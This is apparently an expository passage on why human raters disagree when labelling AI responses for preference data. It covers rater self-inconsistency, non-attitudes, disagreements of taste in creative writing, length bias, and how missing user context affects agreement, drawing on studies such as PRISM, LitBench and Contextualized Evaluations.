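In the first four tasks combined, self-disagreement was 25.8% and inter-rater disagreement was 33.3%. Raters' own inconsistency would therefore account for more than three-quarters of the disagreement between them. The rest still matters because it reflects the square of the gap between two raters' probabilities, so a small remainder can correspond to a large gap. For offensive language, the remainder was 6.1 points, which corresponds to a gap of about 25 points if the gap is the same for every item.

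The proportions don't carry over to ordinary datasets, because the researchers picked items on which earlier raters had disagreed. Among the tasks, people differed from each other most on natural language inference. The researchers had expected people to hold stable and different views on offensiveness and sentiment, and to differ less on linguistic questions.

Consistency also varied more from person to person in the hate speech experiment than in the four-task experiment. In the four-task experiment, everyone repeated between 67.5% and 81.5% of their labels, so there were no obviously unreliable people to remove. In the hate speech experiment, the range was 20.0% to 91.6%. The formula's assumptions can't produce a rate of 20%, because even someone answering by coin toss would repeat about half of their answers. That rater must have changed something between rounds, perhaps their standard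 for what counts as hateful.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use repeat labels to explain the disagreements in the four-task experiment. They expected an item to be subjective if raters were consistent with themselves but not with each other, and ambiguous or difficult if they were consistent with neither. By this test, 14.5% of items were subjective and 36.5% were ambiguous or difficult. But when two researchers sorted the items by hand, their agreement with each other (kappa) ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, and their categories were not significantly related to the raters' agreement rates. Repeat labels can show how much of a disagreement comes from instability, but in this test they didn't show why an item was unstable.

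Experts also change their own ratings. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, asked researchers and IT professionals to re-score business proposals after about three months. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one. The paper doesn't report how many cases were re-scored, and these percentages are all exact eighths, so they could come from as few as eight cases. A one-point change also doesn't necessarily reverse a preference, since an expert could raise the scores of two proposals and still prefer the same one.

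Even the person who designed a labelling scheme can fail to reproduce her own labels. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports on one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries between episodes were fairly stable, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but the kappas for the functions were only 0.17 to 0.29.

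The expert had designed the scheme, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the changes. In two of the myths, the expert often marked the same function as starting one step earlier or later on a later reading, as if keeping the overall story but moving the turning points. This is only one person, though, and the scheme named the functions without defining them. Written definitions might have made the labels more stable.

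### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Repeat studies usually assume that a rater has a preference but reports it imperfectly. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that there may be no preference to report. They want developers to check this before deciding how to combine labels from different people.

They draw on two ideas from research on human judgement. The first is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no real opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse described it in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Later survey researchers suggested that people answer anyway because they want to cooperate or don't want to look ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option can shift the distribution of answers dramatically.

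The second idea is the constructed preference, which the psychologist Paul Slovic set out in 1995. A person making an unfamiliar choice often has no existing ranking of the options, so she builds one from whatever considerations come to mind. Her answer therefore depends on how the question is asked. People may choose one option but give a higher score to the one they rejected, and they react differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% death rate, although the two rates describe the same outcome.

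The probability p describes constructed preferences quite naturally. If a rater thinks of vividness on most days and brevity on others, she might choose the lively bear story 75% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. They object to treating every unstable label this way, because a rater with a non-attitude has no preference for training to recover.

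Non-attitudes and constructed preferences can look identical in the ratings. A rater who has no view might choose A half the time, and so might a rater who is torn between two good reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore classify unstable scores partly by the content of the response. They call the scores non-attitudes if nothing in the response gives a plausible reason to like or dislike it, and constructed preferences if the response raises conflicting considerations.

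They add two more categories. A measurement artifact is an answer that reflects confusion or carelessness, and a genuine preference is a real attitude, though it may not yet be fully settled. The remedy differs in each case:

- exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight;
- ask better questions where raters are constructing preferences;
- repair the task, or screen the raters, when there are artifacts;
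- train on genuine preferences, including those that conflict.

Consistency tests can't detect a gap in the guideline like the two readings of "concise". If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can agree with themselves perfectly, and the formula counts all of their disagreement as a difference between people.

### The evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms

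Ghafouri and colleagues looked for self-disagreement in two existing datasets that weren't designed to measure it. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful prompts are. The researchers used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. Ratings were inconsistent in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

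These percentages are not rates of self-contradiction, because similar prompts are not identical. In PRISM, nearly all of the 136 inconsistent cases involved the same prompt, but only 65 involved the same response. In the others, the person may have thought one response was better. The paper also reports an average difference of 23.7 points over all 683 cases, which is hard to reconcile with four-fifths of them differing by less than 15.

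The same problem affects PluriHarms, where the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that four of the seven pairs differed in ways that should change the rating. In one, for example, the first prompt is about gaining the trust of children under 12, and the second is about gaining the trust of teenagers aged 14 to 16. A person who rates the first as 20 points more harmful has noticed a relevant difference but still counts among the 36%.

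The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent offer a better test. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these cases. In the most extreme example, one person gave 100 to one request to tamper with a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to another. But the first request involves ignoring alarms and the second involves maximising power output. The first was rated 15 points higher on average, so many people may have seen a real difference in danger.

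A pair of prompts about computer security is more convincing. In both, the user asks how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses, but in one the user asks what a security researcher would do, and in the other the user mentions studying the subject. The average ratings were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3), but for 22.2% of people the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. Since the shifts went in both directions, a shared reaction to the wording can't explain them. This comparison still tests sensitivity to wording, not whether people agree with themselves when they rate the same item twice.

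Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM cases to 44 in which the prompt, the response and the model that wrote it were all identical.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
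| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeats the question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that an insurrection's leader can't be a good person | 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected all 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points. They don't report how many identical items received similar scores, so the table can't show how often people contradict themselves. The 57% figure is the share of these inconsistent cases that the researchers attributed to non-attitudes, not the share of all preference labels that are non-attitudes.

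The explanations also depend on the researchers' judgement. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of those on subjective or value-laden content. This pattern follows largely from the rule that a greeting gives nobody a plausible reason for a preference, though they treat it as support for their categories. A person might have a constructed preference about a greeting if she scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 50 when thinking about how impressive it is and at 100 when thinking about whether it is appropriate.

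Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency changes the overall result. In PluriHarms, raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than raters with above-median inconsistency did. Removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Random errors tend to cancel out as more people vote. But if inconsistent raters also lean towards calling prompts harmless, adding more raters won't correct the average. A developer who filters raters for consistency would then also be changing the standard of harm.

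It is less clear that the inconsistency causes the leniency. Someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 has little room to vary, so they will look more consistent than someone who uses the whole scale, and will also have a higher average. Removing raters at random would flip some close majorities as well, so the 18.6% needs a comparison with random removal of the same number of people. A flipped verdict is also not necessarily a better one, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that it remains an open question whether filtering or weighting people this way would improve a reward model.

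### How fixed the limit is

Ghafouri and colleagues report that some raters are inconsistent even though they pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, which suggests that inattention doesn't fully explain the problem. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it when hiring raters.

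The hate speech experiment supports this reply. Six of the 28 people who finished both rounds failed at least one attention check, but Abercrombie and colleagues report that agreement was comparable with or without those six. Attention checks use clear cases, so they catch people who aren't reading but reveal little about people who read carefully and can't decide.

Closer supervision may achieve more. The hate speech raters, who had a one-sentence definition and two examples, agreed with themselves at a kappa of 0.49. Abercrombie and colleagues contrast this with an earlier project on abusive language, in which more closely supervised experts reached 0.89. The texts differed, so supervision may not explain the whole gap, but the comparison suggests that the limit depends partly on how a developer runs the project.

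Clearer wording can help when a rater wavers between readings of the guideline. If the guideline says whether a chatbot should take sides on public figures, the rater who scored the Kanye West reply 87 and then 54 no longer has to decide that for herself. A rule such as "prefer the shorter story" would also bring self-agreement close to 100%, but a rater would be no surer which bear story she likes.

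A tie option lets raters record that they have no preference, but it can lower measured self-agreement. Suppose a rater clearly prefers A half the time and has no preference the other half. If she has to choose when she has no preference, she tosses a coin. With two options, she picks A 75% of the time, so her self-agreement is 62.5% and she reverses herself 37.5% of the time. With a tie option, she picks A half the time and "tie" half the time, so her self-agreement falls to 50%, but she never reverses herself. A developer who looks only at self-agreement would conclude that the tie option had made her less reliable.

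Repeated labels are the most direct remedy, though they don't help on pairs where the rater has no preference (p = 0.5). If a rater chooses A with probability p = 0.8 and judges the pair five times, the majority of her answers will favour A about 94% of the time. Two identical raters would then disagree on 11% of pairs, compared with 32% when each judges once. If the second rater instead has q = 0.2, repeats would raise their disagreement from 68% to 89%, because they remove noise that had been hiding a real difference.

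Asking many people once can also make the overall label more stable. In the hate speech experiment, the majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of items, compared with 74.5% for individual labels. But a majority label can be stable while a large minority consistently disagrees with it, so it can't replace asking the same person again.

All these calculations fail if raters remember their first answers. Suppose two identical raters have p = 0.8, and each remembers and repeats her earlier choice on half of the repeated pairs. Each rater's measured self-agreement will be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68, or 84%, but the two will still agree with each other only 68% of the time. The formula will count the 16-point gap as a difference between the raters, even though they are identical.

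Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported self-agreement. Where the interval between ratings was known, most had raters repeat the items in the same session. Two of the papers compared different intervals, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew. In the hate speech experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues saw no further decline after two weeks, though they had few data points.

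Two weeks is therefore a sensible minimum, and the three days in the memory study may have been too short, especially because participants were reading about their own lives. But over several months, a rater may learn more about the subject or change her mind for good reasons, and the formula would count that as self-disagreement too.

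## Disagreements of taste over style, tone and creative quality

Suppose two raters judge the bear stories five times over several months. One always chooses the lively page with dialogue, and the other always chooses the eight plain sentences. Neither has misread the guideline or missed an error. Most people would call this a difference of taste and say that neither rater is wrong.

### Faultless disagreement and practised judges

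Philosophers call this a faultless disagreement. Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines it as a case where one person believes something that another denies and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity thinks Picasso is better. Both know the artists' work and have thought about it carefully, and neither would be better off for changing her mind.

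Kölbel accepts that some opinions about taste can be at fault. If Bob thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, he could correct his opinion by looking at a photograph. A rater who skims the second of two poems is in Bob's position, so a disagreement between raters counts as one of taste only if both have read both responses properly.

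There is a simple argument that faultless disagreement is impossible. If Olivia believes that Matisse is better and Felicity believes that he isn't, one of them believes something untrue and has therefore made a mistake. Kölbel rejects this conclusion and defends a form of relativism on which the truth of a claim about taste can depend on perspective. Some philosophers accept that one of the two is wrong, but add that she reasoned flawlessly and couldn't have known. Others hold that Olivia and Felicity are each describing their own preferences and so don't really disagree. In *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, Schafer (2011) argues that the kind of faultlessness found in disputes about taste is compatible with realism.

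A developer doesn't have to choose between these theories. Even if one rater is wrong about the bear stories, more careful reading wouldn't reveal which one, so the developer has no grounds for discarding either label. The wording of the question still matters. Opposite answers to "Which do you prefer?" can both be true because raters are describing their own preferences, whereas opposite answers to "Which is better?" may contradict each other.

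In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume denied that all tastes are equal. He thought ranking the minor poet John Ogilby alongside Milton was as absurd as claiming that a molehill is as high as a mountain. For Hume, the standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of good critics, who have sound sense, notice fine details, are practised at judging and comparing works, and have put prejudice aside.

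If Hume is right, practice should bring raters closer together even when nobody tells them what to like, and two groups that train separately should end up with the same favourites. If neither side in a disagreement of taste is ever mistaken, training can produce agreement only by teaching everyone the trainer's taste. Two groups with different trainers would then agree among themselves but disagree with each other. Both accounts predict high agreement within a single trained group, so finding it can't show which is right.

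Hume didn't expect complete convergence either. He thought a reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that some people enjoy concise writing while others enjoy a rich and copious style. He called such preferences "innocent and unavoidable". He would probably expect trained raters to agree in rejecting a badly written bear story but to keep disagreeing about the dialogue.

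### Length, format and tone

Zhang and colleagues examined two responses about gold and silver necklaces. The long one goes through a list of factors, while the short one explains that the choice depends on individual preference. One rater may like the list and another may find it tiresome. Earlier research had found that preference labels lean towards longer responses overall, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about length.

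Raters can show the same overall preference whether they share a tendency or differ in their individual tastes. Suppose the raters on a project choose the longer response 65% of the time. They might all choose it on the same 65% of pairs, and then any two of them would always agree. Or 65% of the raters might always choose the longer response while the other 35% always choose the shorter one. Two raters picked at random would then agree only 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). A developer can tell these situations apart only by looking at each rater's choices over many pairs.

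The usual correction for length bias works only on a preference for length that raters share. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, paired stories from a Reddit writing forum and counted the one with more upvotes as the winner. The longer story won 65.25% of the time, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won about equally often. When they skipped this step, the reward model trained on the data strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs. Balancing is a reasonable correction if everyone is slightly too impressed by length, but it doesn't resolve disagreements between raters who always want longer stories and those who always want shorter ones.

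Raters often disagree about format because they disagree about what kind of text the response is. With the two hot pot comparisons, someone who wants to look up the broth may prefer headings to a numbered list, while someone reading for pleasure may find that either one breaks up the text. A guideline can settle this in advance. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) told raters of creative writing to give low scores to responses that follow a rigid template, such as starting every paragraph with a subheading. That rule makes sense for a short story but not for a comparison of soups.

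Raters can disagree about tone even when the substance of two responses is identical. A user might write, "I didn't get the job. Can you fix my cover letter?" and get two responses with the same corrected letter. One begins with three sentences of sympathy and encouragement, and the other begins with the letter itself. One rater finds the sympathy kind and another finds it false. Tone is not among the ten causes that Zhang and colleagues list, so this disagreement would probably fall under verbosity or aesthetic taste in their scheme.

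People also want different tones for different purposes. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, quote the novelist Vauhini Vara, who criticized ChatGPT's fiction by describing its voice as "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". These qualities would do little harm in a cover letter, so a rater could agree with Vara about fiction and still prefer a cheerful cover letter.

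### Experiments on creative writing

Taste seems hardest to argue with when it concerns literary quality. Zhang and colleagues' two "Jabberwocky" bean recipes both do what the user asked. One begins "In the mumbling pot where the sizzle-hiss plays" and the other "In a kitchen-bramble, where the skillets sing", and it is hard to imagine a fact that would settle which is better.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested whether expert readers nevertheless agree. They asked writers with master's degrees in creative writing, and three AI models, to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The models first worked from a prompt. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further (fine-tuned it) on the complete works of individual authors. Twenty-eight of the writers and 516 college-educated members of the public compared one human and one AI excerpt at a time, without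 knowing which was which. They had to choose which excerpt was better written and which was more faithful to the author's style. The writers never judged their own excerpts.

| Readers | AI excerpts | Chose AI for quality | Kappa, quality | Kappa, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Prompted | 27% | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Trained writers | Fine-tuned | 58% | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| General readers | Prompted | 57% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
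| General readers | Fine-tuned | 70% | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The two percentages for prompted excerpts follow from the published odds ratios. The kappas for quality correspond to raw agreement of roughly 77% and 84% among the trained writers, and 55% and 63% among the general readers. The trained writers therefore agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, but still disagreed on about one comparison in five.

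The experts seem to share a standard of good prose, though the experiment doesn't show how well they would agree about two human writers, because every pair compared a human with an AI. A shared dislike of recognisable AI prose probably explains some of their agreement about the prompted excerpts. The more confidently a commercial detector identified an excerpt as AI writing, the less the trained writers liked it, and stylistic features, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4% of that effect. But the detector caught 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so if the experts had agreed only because they recognised AI prose, their agreement on quality should have fallen after fine-tuning. Instead, it rose from 0.41 to 0.67.

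It also can't show where the standard comes from. The expert readers all came from leading American writing programmes. Hume would say practice had taught them to notice what is in the writing, but the programmes may equally have taught them what to like. Fein and colleagues point out that creative writing courses at different institutions assign very similar reading, and take this as evidence that people's preferences converge, but it is also a reason to expect graduates to have similar tastes. They also mention a 1982 study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile in which expert writers agreed closely when ranking poetry and prose, but that agreement has the same two possible explanations. Comparing experts from separate literary traditions would be a better test.

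The general readers leaned towards AI writing as a group but barely agreed about individual pairs. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement to diverse tastes. That may be right, though some of the disagreement could come from individual readers judging inconsistently.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, describe a similar experiment with 28 expert and 131 lay judges. The experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models worked from a prompt, but preferred AI writing in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. The lay judges preferred AI writing in both conditions. A developer collecting preferences on the prompted excerpts would therefore have trained a model towards different prose depending on which group it hired. Interviews with the expert writers also complicate Hume's appeal to practised judges, because learning that they had preferred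 AI writing made them less confident in their own taste, and some wondered what good writing is.

The preferences of a large crowd are easier to predict than those of the individuals in it. A reward model that Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit votes picked the more popular story in 78% of new pairs. They then had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 crowdworkers to compare the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest. The crowdworkers chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time. One reason for the drop may be that a vote total averages out individual tastes, while each crowdworker judges alone. Another may be that the reward model was trained on human stories but was scoring AI ones.

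Agreement also seems to depend on how much two texts differ in quality, as Hume's remark about Ogilby and Milton suggests. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on professional writers' edits of AI paragraphs. Nine experienced writers agreed with its choices 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% when its scores for the two texts differed by more than a point.

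Ying and colleagues tried to isolate creative quality by first removing responses with factual or serious grammatical errors. Their 11 raters had eight hours of training, including group discussion of 50 examples, and scored each text from 0 to 3. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three raters preferred the same text and the scores were at least one point apart. They don't report how often the raters agreed, and the filter removes many of the pairs on which the raters' tastes might have differed. The best reward model they tested matched 81.8% of the remaining English labels, so those labels follow a pattern that a model can detect.

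Length may explain part of the pattern. The researchers describe the pairs as matched for length, but the winning English texts averaged 1,450 words and the losing ones 840. The medians were closer, at 962 and 792, so a few very long winners account for much of the gap. Even so, a rater who likes long stories would have found this test easier than one who likes short ones.

Developers still treat such labels as correct answers. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training reward models, tests them on the 2,480 LitBench comparisons and on 1,959 pairs judged by the public, taken from the benchmark in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*. The other four sets in that benchmark were judged by experts. A reward model scores a point for picking the recorded winner and nothing for picking the other text, however many readers preferred it.

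### Two remedies for one pair of poems

In one prompt from *Beyond Correctness*, a user asks for a modern poem about an old refrigerator in a grandmother's kitchen. The refrigerator no longer cools, the family uses it as a cupboard, and a shopping list is still on the door. The user wants the poem to open with sensory details, convey nostalgia and affection, and use devices such as personification or metaphor.

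Suppose a model writes two poems. Poem A begins, "You hummed us through the winters, patient guard, / and kept our summers sweet behind your door." Poem B begins, "No hum now. Flour, string, a smell of rubber. / The list on the door still wants eggs." Two raters, Ines and Tom, read both carefully. Ines prefers A and Tom prefers B.

The developer could divide quality into criteria. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) did this for short stories, using 14 yes-or-no tests based on what creative writers said they look for. One test is whether the story avoids clichés, and another is whether it has a meaning below the surface. Ten experts applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and three AI models each wrote a story of similar length from each of the twelve plots, so that differences in plot or length wouldn't dominate the results.

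Criteria would help if Ines hadn't noticed that "patient guard" is a worn phrase, or if Tom had missed the affection in the line about eggs. They can also show exactly where two people part ways. Suppose Ines and Tom give identical scores, from 0 to 3, for warmth and freshness:

| | Poem A | Poem B | Ines's weight | Tom's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 3 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Freshness | 1 | 3 | 40% | 60% |

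For Ines, A totals 2.2 and B totals 1.8. For Tom, the totals are reversed. They agree about everything the criteria measure but still prefer different poems. The developer could require equal weights, but here that gives both poems a total of 2, and any other weighting would favor one person's preference over the other's.

People can also agree on the wording of a criterion but interpret it differently. One of the 14 tests is whether a story makes "sophisticated use" of idiom, metaphor or literary allusion, and Ines and Tom could both approve of sophistication while meaning different things by it. Hume saw the same problem among critics, who he wrote all praise elegance and simplicity until they come to particular works and find that they were using the words differently.

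Alternatively, the developer could set a house style, such as "Prefer concrete detail, and let the reader infer the feeling." Ines and Tom would then both choose Poem B. The rule would settle how the assistant should write, but Ines would still like Poem A better, and her label would no longer record that preference.

The rule also doesn't help Ines and Tom choose between two spare, concrete poems, so if the next pair contains two, they will have to use their own judgement. This user asked for affection and for personification or metaphor, so a stricter rule against figures of speech would reward the poem that ignored the request. A house style therefore needs an exception for users who ask for something else.

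### The objection that taste is unwritten criteria

A sceptic might say that "taste" is only a name for criteria nobody has written down yet, because Ines and Tom must be responding to something in the poems that a good enough editor could describe. On this view, a developer who attributes their disagreement to taste has stopped revising the guideline too soon.

Hume tells a story from *Don Quixote* that supports the sceptic. Two men taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Their remarks had sounded like personal quirks but were accurate. Counting clichés may confirm judgments of prose in the same way, since the trained writers in Chakrabarty's experiment marked down prose full of them.

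Some apparent disagreements of taste will disappear when someone identifies the criterion. But finding the key didn't tell anyone how much a trace of leather should count against a good wine. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) treats each reader's verdict on a story as a weighted sum of the story's measurable features, the same arithmetic as in the table above. The readers fall into two main types. One type, mostly lay readers, puts the most weight on linguistic richness and accessibility, including sentence complexity, readability and variety of vocabulary. If this model is right, a complete list of features would explain readers' disagreements without resolving them.

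Ines and Tom use different weights, and nothing in the poems shows that either set is mistaken. The sceptic can reply that the weights are criteria too, so the guideline should state them. But writing down both sets would give the developer two guidelines, which would describe the faultless disagreement exactly without resolving it.

Hume suggests a way to tell which kind of case a developer is facing. He would show a doubtful critic a principle, illustrate it with examples the critic already accepts, and point out that it applies to the work in dispute. If Ines agrees that worn phrases weaken a poem, sees that "patient guard" is one, and switches to Poem B, the guideline was missing a line about clichés. If she agrees about the phrase and still prefers Poem A for its warmth, adding that line won't change her preference. Some other criterion might, so a developer can never be certain that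 the disagreement is purely one of taste. But that becomes more likely with each criterion Ines accepts without changing her mind.

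## Open-ended requests and different assumptions about the user

Many requests include few details, so raters have to imagine who sent them and why. Two raters with the same standards and tastes can then prefer different responses because they have imagined different users.

### One request and three users

Suppose a user types only "Explain Schrödinger's cat", and a model writes two responses. Response 1 explains that a quantum system can be in a mixture of states until someone measures it, and that Erwin Schrödinger devised the thought experiment in 1935 to show how absurd this seems when applied to everyday objects. Response 2 describes a cat in a closed box with a device that may or may not have killed it, and adds that people now use the phrase for anything that stays unsettled until someone looks.

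Three raters agree exactly on how useful each response would be, from 1 to 5, to three possible users:

| Possible user | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A child | 2 | 4 |
| A physics student | 5 | 2 |
| A novelist who wants an image for a woman whose husband is missing | 3 | 4 |

Raters who picture the student will prefer Response 1, while those who picture the child or the novelist will prefer Response 2. If 30% of raters picture the student, two raters picked at random will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). All the raters would choose the same response if they knew who was asking. This is the main difference from taste, since Ines would still like Poem A whatever she learned about the user.

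The user's occupation alone may not be enough. If the novelist's character were a physicist, she might need Response 1.

The bare request is a simplified version of a real prompt that Zhang and colleagues found in MultiPref, in which the user had "overheard the term" and wasn't sure what it meant. A physics student probably wouldn't write that, so a rater who assumes the user is one may simply have overlooked that detail.

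### What a request can leave open

A request can leave the task unclear. "What is a transformer?" could be about an electrical device or a type of neural network, and a good answer to one question is useless for the other. A request can also have a clear task but leave out who is asking and why, as a question about Schrödinger's cat may do. Zhang and colleagues count only requests with unclear tasks as underspecified, and these account for about a fifth of diverging pairs. They put responses that assume different levels of expertise under "complexity".

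Requests with two meanings seem to be rare. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 requests from five datasets that researchers use to test models. GPT-4o labelled 76% open-ended, 19% subjective, 18% incomplete and only 2% ambiguous, with some requests in several categories. An open-ended request doesn't necessarily lack information, so the 76% overstates how many requests do. Three models all classified 1,881 of the requests (53%) as needing more context, which is a more direct estimate.

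Raters can also know the task and the user but disagree about what would help. Suppose someone writes, "My dad has just been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes." One response explains the disease, another offers sympathy, and a third lists what the family should do this week. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater could truthfully call a different response the most helpful.

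Psychologists call it measurement non-invariance when the same question measures different things in different people. Researchers can't detect it by collecting repeated labels from each rater, just as they can't detect the two readings of "concise" that way. If one person reports her weight in kilograms and another in pounds, each will give the same number every time, but the average of their numbers is meaningless. Similarly, asking a rater for the same label five times will only make her reading of "helpful" look more like a firm preference.

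Ghafouri and colleagues suggest other methods, including interviews about how raters understand the criteria and a statistical technique called differential item functioning, which a researcher could use to find groups of raters who usually agree but split on one kind of item. For example, two groups might agree about factual questions but split whenever a user is upset. They might define "helpful" differently, or they might define it the same way but disagree about how much comfort an upset person needs. The researcher would have to interview them to find out which.

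Ghafouri and colleagues argue that if raters understand the question differently, the developer should improve the question rather than build a personalised model for each group. That would work if the developer had one meaning in mind and had failed to state it. But if a guideline defined "helpful" as "informative", raters would agree on a response that serves a frightened son poorly. A better guideline might be "judge by what this user needs", but raters would still have to guess what that is.

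### Giving raters more context

Malaviya and colleagues tested whether raters agree more when they know more about the user. They wrote the missing facts as questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might include the question "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes".

These answers came from models, not real users. Three models wrote up to ten questions per request, each with a set of possible answers, and the researchers kept only the questions that all three models considered important, about nine per request. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question so that the answers together described a consistent person. The researchers asked 251 people to check the questions and answers for 154 requests. Majorities judged about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

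The experiment had three conditions. In the first, neither the raters nor the models saw any context. In the second, only the raters saw it. In the third, the models also saw it before writing their responses. Three people judged each pair of responses and could call a tie. Each condition covered about 100 requests for each pair of models.

| Models compared | No context | Raters see context | Raters and models see context |
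|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% (47%) | 75.0% (52%) | 76.0% (55%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% (38%) | 71.3% (48%) | 74.7% (53%) |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% (48%) | 74.0% (51%) | 74.3% (53%) |

The first figure in each cell is the published rate, the share of labels that match the most common label for that pair of responses. These rates look high because a pair scores 67% when only two of its three raters agree. The figure in brackets, calculated from the published results, is how often two raters chose the same option.

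Agreement rose in every row, but among human raters the only statistically significant increase was for Claude and Llama when the models also had context. Even with about nine facts about the user, two raters chose different options nearly half the time. In some of these mismatches one rater called a tie, but all three raters agreed on only 34% to 37% of comparisons in the last condition. Missing context therefore seems to explain only part of the disagreement on these requests.

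Context may explain even less than the table suggests. Raters who saw it had to check both responses against every answer in it before giving an overall preference, while the other raters gave their preference directly. This checking could raise agreement by making people read more carefully. It might also explain why raters with context mentioned surface qualities such as style roughly 5 to 7 percentage points less often in their written reasons, across human and model judges.

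Context also changed which model won, but mainly because the models responded differently when they had it. Without context, human raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40% (40 requests to 33), a lead that could easily be due to chance. When raters and models both had context, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%, and the ranking of Gemma and Jamba also reversed. When only the human raters saw the context, neither ranking reversed. With model judges, showing the context to the judges alone was enough to reverse the ranking in all three pairs, although one pair had started almost level.

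### Choosing a user before choosing a response

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, propose splitting the judgement in two. A developer first settles the context, and then a rater or a model judges which response is better in that context. They define the overall usefulness *u* of response *y* to request *x* as an average over the possible contexts *z*:

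u(x, y) = Σ p(z | x) × u((x, z), y)

Here p(z | x) is the probability that the request was made in context *z*. Suppose half the people who ask about Schrödinger's cat are children, 30% are physics students and 20% are novelists. With the scores in the earlier table, Response 1 averages 3.1 and Response 2 averages 3.4. If children and students each make up 40% instead, Response 1 averages 3.4 and Response 2 averages 3.2. Two raters could therefore argue about which response is better when their actual disagreement is about how many students use the chatbot.

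Pitis and colleagues also show that a reward model's error has an upper limit with two parts. Let Δ be the true difference in usefulness between two responses and Δ̂ the model's estimate of it. If *c* is the real context and *ĉ* is the one the model assumes, then:

error ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first part comes from misjudging what the real user would prefer, and the second from judging for the wrong user. The same calculation applies to a rater. If a child is asking, the true difference is 2 − 4 = −2. A rater who pictures a student gets 5 − 2 = +3, so her error is 5. All of it comes from the second part, because she would have scored both responses correctly for a child, so more training in how to judge explanations wouldn't help her.

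To test whether models use context, the researchers built a dataset in which the preferred response depends entirely on it. In one example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A response about nutrition and history is better for a nutrition class, while one about the economics of the pizza industry is better for a business competition. Without context, the tested models picked the intended response about half the time, as expected. People who saw the context picked it in 97% of 100 samples when the context was a criterion and 95% when it was a short scenario.

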